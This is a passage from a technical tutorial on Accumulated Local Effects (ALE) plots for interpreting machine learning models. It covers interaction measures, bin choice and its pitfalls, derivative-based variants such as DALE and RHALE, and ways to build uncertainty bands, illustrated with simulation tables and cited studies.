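An analyst with dozens of features needs to know which curves to distrust before drawing all these plots. Zhu and Apley compare two measures of a feature's importance. The main effect is the variance of the ALE curve's height over the data. The total effect also includes interactions with other features, so a total effect much larger than the main effect is a sign that the curve hides interactions.

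To calculate the total effect, Zhu and Apley keep each row's difference instead of averaging within bins. Adding up one difference from each bin, from left to right, gives a path. If n rows are split evenly into K bins, there are n/K paths. They shift the paths to meet at a point near the feature's average, and the total effect is the variance of the heights of all the paths. They prove that the total effect is never smaller than the main effect, and that the two are equal only if the model is additive in the feature.

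The answer depends on which differences form a path. Quantile paths join the smallest differences from every bin into one path, the next smallest into another, and so on. A random forest's predictions are jagged, so this sorting makes random variation look like an interaction. Connected paths instead join rows with similar values of the other features. To find them, the algorithm repeatedly splits the rows of every bin at the median of one feature, choosing the feature that makes the differences in the two halves least alike.

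The main simulation has 10,000 observations of four features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is the sum of a straight-line effect of x₁, a quadratic effect of x₂, an S-shaped effect of x₃ and the interaction 13.86(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), plus noise. Each of these four terms has a variance of 4/3, and x₄ has no effect. The correlation is 0.9 between x₂ and x₃, 0.2 between x₁ and x₃, and zero for the other pairs. The table gives the square roots of the variances, so its values are in the units of the prediction.

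| Feature | True main | True total | Network main | Network total, connected | Forest main | Forest total, quantile | Forest total, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.15 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 2.17 | 1.69 |
| x₂ | 1.15 | 1.63 | 1.17 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 2.14 | 1.65 |
| x₃ | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The neural network's values are almost exactly right. For the random forest, quantile paths wrongly indicate that x₃ interacts with another feature, while connected paths almost eliminate this error. Common importance measures based on extrapolation did worse on the forest, ranking x₃ above x₂. However, the table comes from a single simulated dataset in which the two interacting features are independent, so it doesn't test an interaction between strongly correlated features, where ALE curves are hardest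 to interpret.

On the bike data, with the logarithm of rentals as the outcome, the working-day indicator had a main effect of 0.09 and a total effect of 0.56. A reader of its ALE plot would think that it hardly matters, but only the hour had a larger total effect. Zhu and Apley then used second-order ALE and found that the indicator interacted most strongly with the hour.

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl proposed two other measures in 2020 that describe the whole model. One of them, main effect complexity, is based on the average number of straight pieces needed to approximate a feature's ALE curve to a chosen accuracy. A straight line needs one piece and a U needs at least two. A high value shows that the ALE curves bend, but not whether the curve for any individual row does.

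Interaction strength is the share of the variation in predictions that remains after adding up all the ALE main effects:

interaction strength = Var(f − sum of the ALE curves) / Var(f)

This measure is zero for an additive model. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) notes that it is one number for all the features together, so it cannot identify the feature responsible. Zhu and Apley suggest a similar calculation that also subtracts the second-order effects. If much of the variation remains, there are interactions among three or more features, so looking at pairs isn't enough.

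For the product model, the main effect of x₁ is ρ²/2 and its total effect is 1 − ρ²/2, both expressed as variances. The interaction strength is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²).

| ρ | Main effect of x₁ | Total effect of x₁ | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.0002 |

Both warnings are as strong as possible when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.9, the two ALE curves together reproduce 98% of the variation in predictions, because x₁x₂ is close to ½(x₁² + x₂²) wherever there are data. The gap between the total and main effects still gives some warning. When ρ = 0.99, that gap has almost disappeared too, even though the model's response to x₁ is a straight line for every row.

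## How should bins be chosen and the density of the data be shown?

The shape of an ALE curve depends on the bins, even when no features interact, because ALE calculates the curve's height only at the bin edges.

### Too wide

Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 10, and a model predicts 0 everywhere except for a U-shaped dip between 4 and 6:

f(x) = −10 × (1 − (x − 5)²)

The dip is 10 units deep and 2 units wide. With K bins of equal width, the ALE curve looks like this:

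| K | Edges inside the dip | Depth on the plot | Width on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | none | 0 | no dip |
| 7 | 4.29 and 5.71 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 4.55 and 5.45 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4.5, 5 and 5.5 | 10 | 2 |

With five bins, the dip fits exactly between the edges at 4 and 6. The prediction is 0 at both edges, so the local effect is zero and the curve is flat. Four bins do better than five or seven, but only because one of their edges happens to fall at the bottom of the dip.

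A dip like this can't vanish if the bins are narrower than the dip, because at least one bin edge then falls inside it. If the bins are half as wide as the dip, the plot shows at least 75% of its depth, and if they are a quarter as wide, at least 94%. However, nobody knows the width of the dip in advance.

Wide bins also move rows a long way from where they were observed, which brings back the extrapolation that ALE is meant to avoid. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) tested this with a function that changes gently where x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, as they are in the data, and very fast elsewhere. The squared error of the ALE curve, divided by the variance of the true curve, was 100 with one bin, 5 with three bins and 0.3 with 20.

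### Too narrow

Narrow bins have no downside if the model is additive in the feature. If the feature interacts with others, the average over the few rows in a narrow bin is noisy, and the estimation variance grows roughly in proportion to K/n, where K is the number of bins and n is the number of rows.

Fritz, in *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, shows how the number of bins affects the curve, using 100 rows of two correlated features. For the additive function (x₁ − 4)(x₁ − 5)(x₁ − 6) + x₂³, two bins gave a straight line and ten gave a good approximation. Fritz then multiplied the two parts instead of adding them. Above x₁ = 7.5, where x₂ is usually large and x₂³ varies widely, the curve with 25 bins was worse than the one with ten. Each of the 25 bins had only four rows, so a few unusually high values of x₂ were enough to distort a local effect. Because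 the curve is a running sum, such an error also shifts everything to the right of it.

There is no standard number of bins. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 quantile bins, and Chang and Chang use 40. Apley used 100 for the bike data, or about 174 rows per bin. He used 500, or about 60 rows per bin, for a model that predicts who earned more than $50,000, trained on 1994 US census data for 30,162 people. Chang and Chang had 200 to 800 rows, which gave them only 5 to 20 per bin. The number of rows per bin is a better guide to the noise than K, but how many rows are enough depends on how strongly the feature interacts with others.

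### Quantiles or equal widths

Quantile bins have roughly equal numbers of rows, and equal-width bins cover equal stretches of the axis. For a skewed feature the two are very different. Take 1,000 rows from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which the largest value is typically about 7.5, and cut the range into ten bins:

| | Quantile bins | Equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|
| First bin | 0.1 wide, 100 rows | 0.75 wide, about 530 rows |
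| Last bin | 5.2 wide, 100 rows | 0.75 wide, about 2 rows |

Equal-width bins are coarse where most of the data are, and the right end of the curve is estimated from a few rows. Quantile bins are usually better because they show detail where there are data to support it.

However, the last quantile bin covers more than two thirds of the axis. The plot connects only two points there, so it shows one long straight segment, which a reader may take as evidence that the effect is linear. Even a symmetric hump peaking at 4.9 would appear as a flat segment. Half of the 100 rows in this bin have values below 3, and the calculation moves all of them to 7.5.

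Using more bins helps, but it may not fix the curve where data are sparse. With K = 100, the last bin has ten rows and still covers nearly 40% of the axis. Fritz found the same problem with the function sin(10x₁) · x₂ and 1,000 rows, where x₁ was normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. The function repeats every 0.63 units of x₁. With 20 bins, even the narrowest bin was wider than half a wave, and the curve missed nearly all the peaks. With 100 bins, the curve was reasonable for x₁ between about 6 and 14 but wrong further out. With 1,000 bins, one for each row, the ends were still wrong, and the curve near the mean was slightly worse than with 100 bins because each local effect came from a single value of x₂.

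One remedy is to leave out the ends of the curve. Heiß and colleagues dropped the first and last of their 100 grid points for this reason. An analyst could plot only the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile and say so in the caption.

A quantile bin can also be wide in the middle of the range. In the eight-row example, each bin has two rows, but the third bin, from −0.5 to 1, is 1.5 wide because there are no data between −0.5 and 0.5, a gap that includes the bottom of the U at 0. The local effect calculation moves both of the bin's rows, at 0.5 and 1, to −0.5. This does no harm here because the formula for f is exact. With a fitted model, the prediction for x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = −1 would be a guess, since the nearest training rows with that x₂ are at x₁ = −1 and 0.5.

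### Ties and empty bins

Tied values can leave far fewer quantile bins than requested. In the census data, education has only 16 levels, so nearly all of Apley's 500 bin edges for it were duplicates.

A large group of tied rows can also make the curve sensitive to small choices in the software. Suppose 60 of 100 patients smoke no cigarettes and the other 40 all smoke different amounts. With K = 10, the first six quantiles are zero. If the lowest edge is zero and the first bin includes it, that bin contains the 60 non-smokers and the ten lightest smokers. The first segment of the curve then mostly describes what the model predicts if non-smokers start smoking. If the lowest edge is just below zero, the non-smokers get their own bin of almost no width, and the next segment depends only on the ten lightest smokers. If smoking interacts with other features in the model, the two curves can differ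 a lot.

Equal-width bins are often empty where data are sparse. Quantile bins can also be empty if their edges come from a different dataset, for example when someone uses edges from the training data to plot a curve for new data. Heiß and colleagues set their edges from the true distribution of the feature and varied the sample size. For a feature without interactions, the error was substantial while there were fewer rows than bins, which guarantees that some bins are empty. The error fell sharply to almost zero once there were as many rows as bins.

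An empty bin has no data for estimating a local effect, so the software has to fill one in. In second-order plots, Apley copies the value from the nearest cell that has data. In the eight-row example, we might split the third bin at 0 to show the bottom of the U, but the new bin from −0.5 to 0 would be empty. The curve would turn at 0 if we extended the slope of the bin on the left, turn at −0.5 if we extended the slope of the bin on the right, and be flat between those points if we set the slope to zero. Because the turning point would depend entirely on the rule we chose, it is better to merge an empty bin with a neighbour or leave a visible break in the curve.

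### Models that predict in steps

Tree models make the choice of bins harder, because their predictions can change a lot over a short distance. Fritz used a function that equals 10 when x₁ is between 4.9 and 5.1 and 0 otherwise, with 100 rows spread evenly from 0 to 10. With 20 or 30 bins, the ALE curve was flat. The bump appeared with 50 bins, but only because a bin edge happened to fall between the two rows inside the bump.

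Even when the curve includes a step, the step's height may be unreliable. In another of Fritz's examples, moving x₁ across a threshold at 3.33 raises the prediction by 3 for some values of x₂ and lowers it by 2 for others. The two groups of rows are equally common near the threshold, so the correct step is +0.5. With 20 bins, the estimate was +3 because it came from five rows, all in the first group. With 50 bins, the estimate for a second step, at 6.67, came from only two rows and was −3 instead of −1.

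Fritz concludes that the theoretical ALE makes no sense for such models because they have no derivative. Apley's finite-difference definition covers them, so the only difficulty is estimation, which is still serious in a dataset of this size. Steps also look like ramps on the plot, because a straight line joins the two edges of each bin. If the plot shows the bin edges, readers can tell that a ramp one bin wide might be a jump.

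### Slopes at the observed points

DALE, short for Differential Accumulated Local Effects, uses the slopes of f at the observations themselves, as *RHALE* later did, instead of moving any rows. Trying another K therefore takes almost no extra computation. Neural network software can also compute the derivatives for all features in one pass. For a network with six hidden layers, 100,000 rows and 100 features, Gkolemis and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for ordinary ALE and a few seconds for DALE.

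Chang and Chang compared the methods on a function similar to the one in *DALE*, using 1,000 rows and no fitted model. The third column shows the errors for their own method, A2D2E.

| K | ALE | DALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 5.01 | 4.99 |

Both alternatives are far more accurate than ALE when the bins are wide. With 40 bins, all three have the same error, which comes from the small number of rows per bin (about 25) and a strong interaction with a noisy feature. Using slopes therefore makes it safe to use few bins, but doesn't reduce the noise when there are many.

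DALE can also miss a U-shaped effect inside a bin. In the dip between 4 and 6, the slopes are negative on the left and positive on the right, so with five bins and evenly spread rows they cancel, and DALE gives a flat curve too. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that DALE is unbiased only if f is linear in the feature within each bin. DALE also requires a differentiable model. Chang and Chang tested it on nearest-neighbour models, whose predictions mostly change in jumps. For the function x₁ + x₂² + 0·x₃ with independent features, they measured an error of 0.195, about the same as drawing a flat line for every feature.

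On the bike data, Gkolemis and colleagues report that DALE was much more accurate than ALE for the hour of the day. With 15 bins, the squared error was 9% of the curve's variance for DALE and 83% for ALE. They measured this error against a reference curve with 200 equal-width bins. Since the hour takes only 24 values, at least 176 of these bins were empty, and each of the others covered about seven minutes around a recorded hour. The reference is therefore very close to what DALE computes, which is the slope at the recorded hours. A network has no training data between 8:00 and 9:00, so its predictions can change in any way there, and the slope at 8:00 may be a poor guide to the difference between the two hours. For a feature like this, the best bins are the steps from one recorded value to the next.

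### Bins of variable width

*RHALE* chooses the bins automatically. Bins should be wide where the average slope is constant, because merging them reduces noise without losing anything, and narrow where it changes. The algorithm looks for the edges that minimize

Σ (1 − α n_k/n) · s_k² · (width of bin k)

where s_k is the standard deviation of the slopes in bin k, n_k is the number of rows in it, and α is usually 0.2. The variance s_k² has two sources. Rows at the same feature value may have different slopes because of interactions, and the average slope may change across the bin. The first source contributes the same total however we cut the range, so minimizing the sum reduces the second. The factor in brackets favours wider bins when the choice makes little difference. For up to about 100 candidate bins, the search takes a couple of seconds.

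One test added an interaction to a function of x₁ with slopes of 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 on five stretches of the range from 0 to 1. The shortest stretches were 0.05 wide. With 500 rows and 30 repetitions, *RHALE* estimated both the local effects and their spread more accurately than any number of equal-width bins. In a test with a parabola, it was close to the best. The results were similar on samples of 1,000 rows from the California housing data. But *RHALE* didn't compare its bins with quantile bins, so the tests don't show how much it would improve on Apley's method.

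The algorithm needs a differentiable model. For a tree, every slope is zero, so all ways of cutting the range score the same. The algorithm also requires a minimum number of rows in each bin, typically n/20, or 5% of the rows. A dip that involves fewer rows than this can't have its own bin, so a lower minimum is better for finding a turning point near the end of the range.

### Designed sampling

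Chang and Chang's method, A2D2E, keeps the bins but measures each row's slope differently. It computes predictions at all the corners of a small cube centred on the row. The slope for a feature is the average prediction on the cube's upper face minus the average on its lower face, divided by the length of an edge. The method requires no derivative, and averaging over many corners makes the slope less sensitive to irregularities in the model.

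In the tests with nearest-neighbour models, A2D2E's error was 4% to 32% smaller than ALE's across all six functions and all three levels of dependence. Chang and Chang write that the gains are largest when features are highly correlated and that they grow with the number of features, but their results don't clearly support either claim. The average reduction was 12% with independent features, 17% at low dependence and 14% at high dependence. The function with the most features, eight, had some of the smallest gains. With independent features, partial dependence was more accurate than both A2D2E and ALE.

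The main drawback is the amount of computation. A cube in p dimensions has 2^p corners, so the 11 features of the bike data would require 2,048 predictions per row, or about 36 million in total. ALE needs 22 per row for all 11 curves. The cube also shifts every feature at once. By default, its edges are as long as a bin is wide, so with more than four features its corners are further from the row than ALE would ever move it. A smaller cube avoids this, and its size hardly affected the results when there were at least ten bins. The analyst still has to choose K, and Chang and Chang acknowledge that ALE is a competitive alternative that needs less computation when the model does not behave erratically away from the data.

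### What to draw beneath the curve

Apley recommends marking the data on second-order plots, but considers this unnecessary for a single feature because every quantile bin has the same number of rows. This is a mistake because equal counts don't show how far apart the rows are, and I think most readers would agree after seeing a curve with a long tail.

 Ties can make the counts unequal as well.

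A rug, a row of small ticks with one for each observation, shows where the data are and where there are gaps. In the eight-row example, a rug makes the gap between −0.5 and 0.5 obvious. With thousands of rows the ticks merge into a solid bar, and 60 tied rows look like one, so a histogram is better for large datasets. But a histogram's bars can hide a gap. With bars one unit wide, the eight rows give counts of 2, 2, 1 and 3, and the gap doesn't show.

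Marking the bin edges, for example with dots on the curve, distinguishes the calculated points from the lines between them. The number of rows in each bin indicates which local effects are likely to be noisy. Quantile bins without ties all have the same count, so one number in the caption is enough, but with equal-width bins it is essential to show the count for each bin. Analysts should add any of these details that a default plot omits.

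According to the documentation for Accelerated Data Science, a software library, ALE needs a nearly uniform distribution of observations. That requirement is stricter than necessary with quantile bins, but sparse tails are still a concern.

None of these marks shows gaps in the joint distribution. If x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and x₂ always equals x₁, both histograms are flat, although almost all of the square spanned by the two features is empty. Suppose a model is reliable only where the two features differ by less than 0.5. With ten bins, ALE changes x₁ by nearly 1 in some rows while x₂ stays fixed, which puts those rows well outside the reliable region. The histogram of x₁ does not show this. A scatterplot of x₁ against each strongly correlated feature, with the bin edges as vertical lines, shows how far the rows move compared with the width of the data envelope.

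Repeating the plot with several values of K, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80, helps to show which features depend on the choice of bins. A dip that appears only with many bins may be a real but narrow effect or may be noise, and the number of rows near it helps to tell which. If a turning point moves by about a bin's width whenever K changes, its location is known no more precisely than that. A turning point that stays in place is probably not a product of the bins, but all these curves use the same model and the same rows, so their agreement is not evidence that either is free of errors.

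## How uncertain is an ALE curve, and what should its band include?

An ALE curve would change if it were computed on a different sample of rows or from a model trained on different data. Many programs draw an uncertainty band around the curve to show this, but the bands differ in which sources of variation they include, and some are narrow only because they omit the largest source.

### Four kinds of error

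Heiß and colleagues measure how far an estimated ALE curve is from the curve for the true function f*, where f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]. They imagine repeating the whole analysis many times, each time with new training data, a new fitted model f and new rows for computing the curve. At any given value of the feature, the mean squared error is then

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

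Model bias is the difference between the true curve and the average ALE curve of the fitted models. If a learning algorithm always smooths away part of a narrow dip, every refit gives a curve that is too shallow there. Only errors in the differences between predictions matter, so a bike model that predicts 20 rentals too many at every temperature has no model bias in its ALE curve for temperature.

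Estimation bias comes from the calculation, when bins are too wide or empty.

Model variance is how much the curve varies across refits of the model on different training data or with different random seeds. Estimation variance is how much it varies when the fitted model f stays the same and only the rows used to compute the curve change.

### Where K/n comes from

For a fixed model and fixed bin edges, the estimation variance of the uncentred curve at x is

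Σ σ_k² / n_k

where the sum runs over the bins up to x, n_k is the number of rows in bin k, and σ_k² is the variance of the differences in prediction within that bin. The variances simply add up because different bins use different rows. (The formula assumes that no bin is empty.) With n/K rows in every bin, it becomes (K/n) Σ σ_k². A PD curve has no factor K, because each point uses all n rows.

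If the feature has no interactions in the fitted model f, every σ_k² is zero and so is the estimation variance. In one of the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, x₄ did not interact with anything in the true function, but its estimation variance was still about 70% of that of x₁, which did. The fitted model, built with the boosted-tree program XGBoost, had presumably learned interactions that do not exist.

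In a smooth model, the variance of the curve's height is roughly proportional to 1/n, whatever K is, because the sum of σ_k² over the bins shrinks as K grows and offsets the factor K/n. Halving the width of the bins halves each row's difference, which divides σ_k² by four. There are then twice as many bins to add up, so the sum halves, which cancels the doubling of K/n. The variance of each segment's slope does grow with K/n, so a curve with many bins looks jagged even if its overall shape is no less certain.

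If a tree's prediction jumps at 12 °C by an amount that depends on the weather, however, narrowing the bin that contains the jump leaves σ_k² unchanged but reduces the number of rows in the bin. The variance of the curve to the right of the jump then grows with K/n.

Heiß and colleagues also computed ALE curves from a known smooth function instead of a fitted model. For a feature with interactions, the error was close to K/n in small samples and moved towards 1/n in larger ones, as expected from this argument.

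### Training data or held-out data?

Analysts disagree about which rows to use for the curve. The training data are usually the largest set available, but the model may have overfitted them. The simulations test this in three settings:

| Setting | True function | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ | four standard normal features, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ |
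| Friedman | 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ | seven independent uniform features |
| Wave interference | √(x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)) | six independent features |

Each setting includes two features that have no effect, and the outcomes have a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. The datasets had 1,250 or 10,000 rows. To each, Heiß and colleagues fit an additive model with added terms for pairs of features, and XGBoost, both in a carefully tuned version and in a deliberately overfit one. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data.

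They computed the curves in three ways. The first used all n rows both to train the model and to compute the curve. The second trained the model on 80% of the rows and computed the curve on the other 20%. The third used five-fold cross-validation. It trained five models, each on four fifths of the rows, computed each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves.

In the correlated setting, the true ALE curve for x₁ is x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1), a lopsided U with its turning point at about −1.1. For tuned XGBoost and n = 1,250, the errors averaged over the curve were:

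| Rows used for the curve | Mean squared error | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (1,250) | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Validation split (250) | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Cross-validation (five sets of 250) | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

The last column is the error minus the variance. Cross-validation had the lowest variance but the most bias, probably because of empty bins. All the curves used about 100 bins, so a set of 250 rows would leave about eight empty on average, while a set of 1,250 would almost never leave any. With n = 10,000, even the smaller sets have almost no empty bins, and the three biases were nearly identical (0.054, 0.054 and 0.056 before squaring).

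So part of the advantage of training data in the table comes from keeping 100 bins for 250 rows. An analyst with a validation set of that size could use 20 bins, which would probably narrow the gap.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that held-out data are preferable in theory, but that training data are safe to use in practice and often better because there are more of them. This is plausible for ALE, since the calculation never uses the recorded outcomes and so involves no accuracy measure that overfitting could inflate. They recommend cross-validation mainly for models that may overfit. For x₁ in the Friedman setting, it reduced the model variance of the overfitted XGBoost from 0.43 to 0.08, because averaging five curves removes many of the quirks of any single fit.

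They acknowledge that they tested only two types of model and few features, and that some of their variance estimates are unstable. Their theory does not cover curves computed on training data or by cross-validation, and they did not study curves computed on rows from a different population than the training data.

### Standard errors for the eight rows

The variance formula also gives standard errors for the eight-row example, with the model and the bin edges fixed. The first bin has differences of −1.25 and −2.25. With only two rows, the standard error of their average is half the gap between them, or 0.5. The other bins work in the same way:

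| Edge | Local effect | Standard error | Running sum | Standard error | Centred curve | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | | | 0 | 0 | 2.125 | 1.20 |
| −1.5 | −1.75 | 0.5 | −1.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.09 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 1 | −3.75 | 1.12 | −1.625 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −3 | 1.87 | −0.875 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.125 | 1.09 |

The standard error of the running sum at x₁ = 2 is √(0.5² + 1² + 1.5² + 1²) = 2.12. A band around the running sum has no width at the left end, where the sum is zero by definition, and widens to the right as each bin adds its own error. This widening doesn't mean that the model or the data are worse on the right, because adding up the same local effects from right to left would give a band that widens to the left.

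Centring changes the shape of the band because the constant c is also an estimate. It depends on the same local effects as the curve, so some of the errors cancel. Writing L₂, L₃ and L₄ for the local effects of the last three bins, the centred height at −0.5 is

0.25 L₂ − 0.5 L₃ − 0.25 L₄

and its standard error is √(0.25² × 1² + 0.5² × 1.5² + 0.25² × 1²) = 0.83. The centred band is narrowest in the middle, and it has a width of its own at the left end.

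Neither band directly shows the uncertainty of the change between two points, which depends only on the bins between them. From −0.5 to 2, the curve rises by 3.75 with a standard error of √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80. The widths of the centred band alone are not enough to calculate this error.

With two rows per bin, the standard errors themselves are hardly reliable. The usual 95% interval for an average of two values multiplies the standard error by 12.7, so the first local effect would be −1.75 ± 6.4.

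### Intervals for each bin

DanaJomar's Python package *PyALE* builds a band from t-intervals, the textbook intervals for an average. Its documentation uses the example of a random forest that predicts diamond prices, with an ALE curve for weight in carats based on 1,000 diamonds and five bins. Between 1.14 and 3 carats, the predicted price rises by $2,946, with a 95% interval of ±$352.

The package draws this interval around the height of the curve at 3 carats. But that height is the sum of all five local effects, so its uncertainty should include all five bins. Combining them as in the eight-row example gives ±396, even before centring. The difference is small here because the last bin is by far the noisiest. With 50 equally noisy bins, the interval for the running sum at the right end should be about seven times as wide as the interval for a single bin.

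DanaJomar also gives the rise between 1.14 and 3 carats as "between 2764 and 3127 with 95% certainty". Those figures come from subtracting the lower limit at one point from the lower limit at the other, then doing the same with the upper limits. The correct interval, using the package's own standard error, is 2,594 to 3,297, which is almost twice as wide.

In *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, Okoli rejects t-intervals because there is no basis for assuming that ALE values follow a t distribution. That objection is too strict when a bin has about 200 diamonds, as here, because a local effect is an average, and averages of many independent values are approximately normal. The more serious problems are that the intervals ignore the other bins and treat the model as fixed.

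### Resampling the rows

A bootstrap can produce the band without adding up standard errors. It draws n rows at random from the dataset with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. It then computes a curve from this resample and repeats both steps, typically 100 or 1,000 times. At each bin edge, a 95% band could run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the curves' heights.

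A data-only bootstrap resamples the rows and keeps the model fixed. The bin edges must stay fixed too. Each resample has its own quantiles, so recomputing the edges would give each curve heights at different feature values. One could interpolate between them, but the band would then mix the noise in the local effects with the movement of the edges, and each curve would miss different details within its bins. Okoli therefore calculates the edges once, from the full dataset.

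When bootstrap resamples share the same bin edges, some resamples can have empty bins. In the eight-row example, 38% of resamples would have at least one. The bootstrap also understates the variance in small bins. Its standard error is about 29% too small for a bin with two rows, but only about 3% too small for a bin with 20.

The ALEPython package draws 10% of the rows each time instead of a full-sized resample. Curves from a tenth of the rows vary about three times as much as curves from all of them, so the band is much too wide for the full-data curve unless someone rescales it. Okoli, however, considers the two methods essentially the same.

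### Refitting the model

Okoli's model bootstrap retrains the model on every resample and computes each curve with the new model. In the main illustration, the model predicts the average mathematics scores of 160 schools from features such as size and the students' mean socioeconomic status. Bootstrapping without retraining hardly changed the plots, and only socioeconomic status had a wide band. The bands for most features were much wider when the model was retrained.

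Okoli attributes the narrow bands to a dataset too small to split into training and test sets, which means the model may be overfitting. A simpler reason is that the model is a generalized additive model without interaction terms, so all the schools in a bin have the same difference in prediction. Resampling the schools can't change a local effect unless a bin becomes empty. The data-only band would have been narrow for any additive model, however badly it fit.

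According to the documentation of the ale package, Okoli's R software, refitting is the appropriate approach for models that have not been cross-validated. However, cross-validation only helps to choose a good model. It does not stop the model from changing with the training data. For x₁ in the Friedman setting, with carefully tuned XGBoost and curves from 1,250 training rows, about two thirds of the ALE curve's variance was model variance. A band for the remaining third would be only 57% as wide as one for the total. For PD, model variance made up 96% of the total, so a fixed-model band would leave out nearly everything. (By Okoli's rule of thumb, datasets under 2,000 rows are probably small, so he might recommend refitting here anyway.)

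Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the Portuguese school data. They plotted the expected mathematics grade against the Portuguese grade, with one band for estimation error and another that added model error. Most of the uncertainty came from the model. Below a grade of 8 or above 17, the wider band spread out, so the true value could be far from the estimate.

Refitting has its own complication, which is that resamples from one dataset overlap. Models trained on them are more alike than models trained on truly new data would be. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use a correction for this when they average the curves of k refits. They estimate the variance of the average as

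(1/k + n_test/n_train) × (variance of the curves across refits)

and build a t-interval with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Without the second term in the brackets, the formula would treat the refits as independent. With 15 refits and 80% of the rows used for training, the correction makes the interval slightly more than twice as wide. In their simulations of PD curves and two measures of feature importance, uncorrected intervals generally contained the target much less often than the nominal 95%. The correction's own assumptions often fail in practice, but it still helped. They did not test ALE, though nothing in the formula is specific to PD.

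If refitting on 100 resamples takes too long, 15 refits with this correction are a reasonable compromise. A fixed-model band can still help check whether each bin has enough rows, as long as it is labeled as fixed-model.

### One point or the whole curve

All the bands so far are pointwise. A pointwise 95% band should contain the target at any single feature value in 95% of analyses, but the chance that it contains the whole curve is lower. A simultaneous band with limits L and U satisfies

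Pr{L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) for all x in the range} = 0.95

where g is the target curve. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) defines bands in this way for survival curves.

We can construct a 95% band for the whole curve from bootstrap curves alone. We calculate the standard error at each edge, and for each resample we find its curve's largest distance from the original, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. If the errors are normal, the new multiplier is at most 2.50 for four edges and 3.48 for 100. It is usually well below these limits, because neighbouring heights on an ALE curve share most of their local effects, so their errors tend to be correlated.

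According to *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters* (2019), a band that uses a single multiplier for the whole range is too wide where neighbouring heights are strongly correlated and too narrow where they are not. This matters when readers are looking for local features. The paper's alternative varies the multiplier so that each part of the range gets its proportional share of the 5% error.

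The simultaneous band is the better of the two for a turning point, because the reader has searched the whole curve for its lowest or highest point. A band alone may not be enough to establish a U shape.

### What refitting cannot reveal

*Improving interpretability in machine learning using confidence intervals in ALE plots* (2025) presents AleCI, an R package whose bootstrapped intervals are supposed to show "the range where the true value of the predictor's effect should exist". Bootstrapping can't guarantee this, because it measures only the curve's variance, and the curve may also be biased.

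In the correlated setting, for example, tuned XGBoost with 1,250 training rows gave a PD curve for x₁ with a variance of only 0.011 but a mean squared error of 0.281. Refits on new data would have agreed closely with one another and been wrong in the same way, most likely because the trees extrapolate badly where x₁ and x₂ differ. The ALE curve's mean squared error was far smaller, at 0.016, but nearly half of it was bias. Freiesleben and colleagues state that their wider band is valid only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, and that nobody can test this assumption.

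Using the same bin edges for every resample hides another bias. If a narrow dip falls between two edges, none of the resampled curves show it, and the band can be very narrow around a flat line.

Refitting also keeps the same type of model, although other types might predict equally well and have different curves. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) addresses this by combining the PD curves of all models whose accuracy is close to the best model's, a group known as a Rashomon set. In a dataset on energy efficiency, the models mostly agreed on the effect of a building's surface area, and 90% of the best model's curve was inside the band. The band widened slightly after a sharp drop near a surface area of 680, and a drop like that is where an analyst would most want to know whether other models agree. ALE curves could be combined in the same way if they all used the same bins.

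Filling in missing values also adds uncertainty. Golchian and Wright removed up to 40% of the values from simulated data and compared ways of replacing them. Filling each gap once, as if the filled-in value were known, made the intervals too narrow. Multiple imputation, which creates several completed datasets and counts the differences between them as uncertainty, gave coverage closest to the intended 95% in most cases.

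A bootstrap that draws single rows also assumes that the rows are independent. Consecutive hours of bike rental share the same weather, so resampling whole days or weeks would be safer.

A band for the uncertainty of an average does not show how much individual rows' responses differ. The shaded band in *RHALE* shows that spread instead. With four times as many rows, the standard errors halve but the spread stays about the same, so a plot's caption needs to specify which of the two the band shows.

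### A reference band from random features

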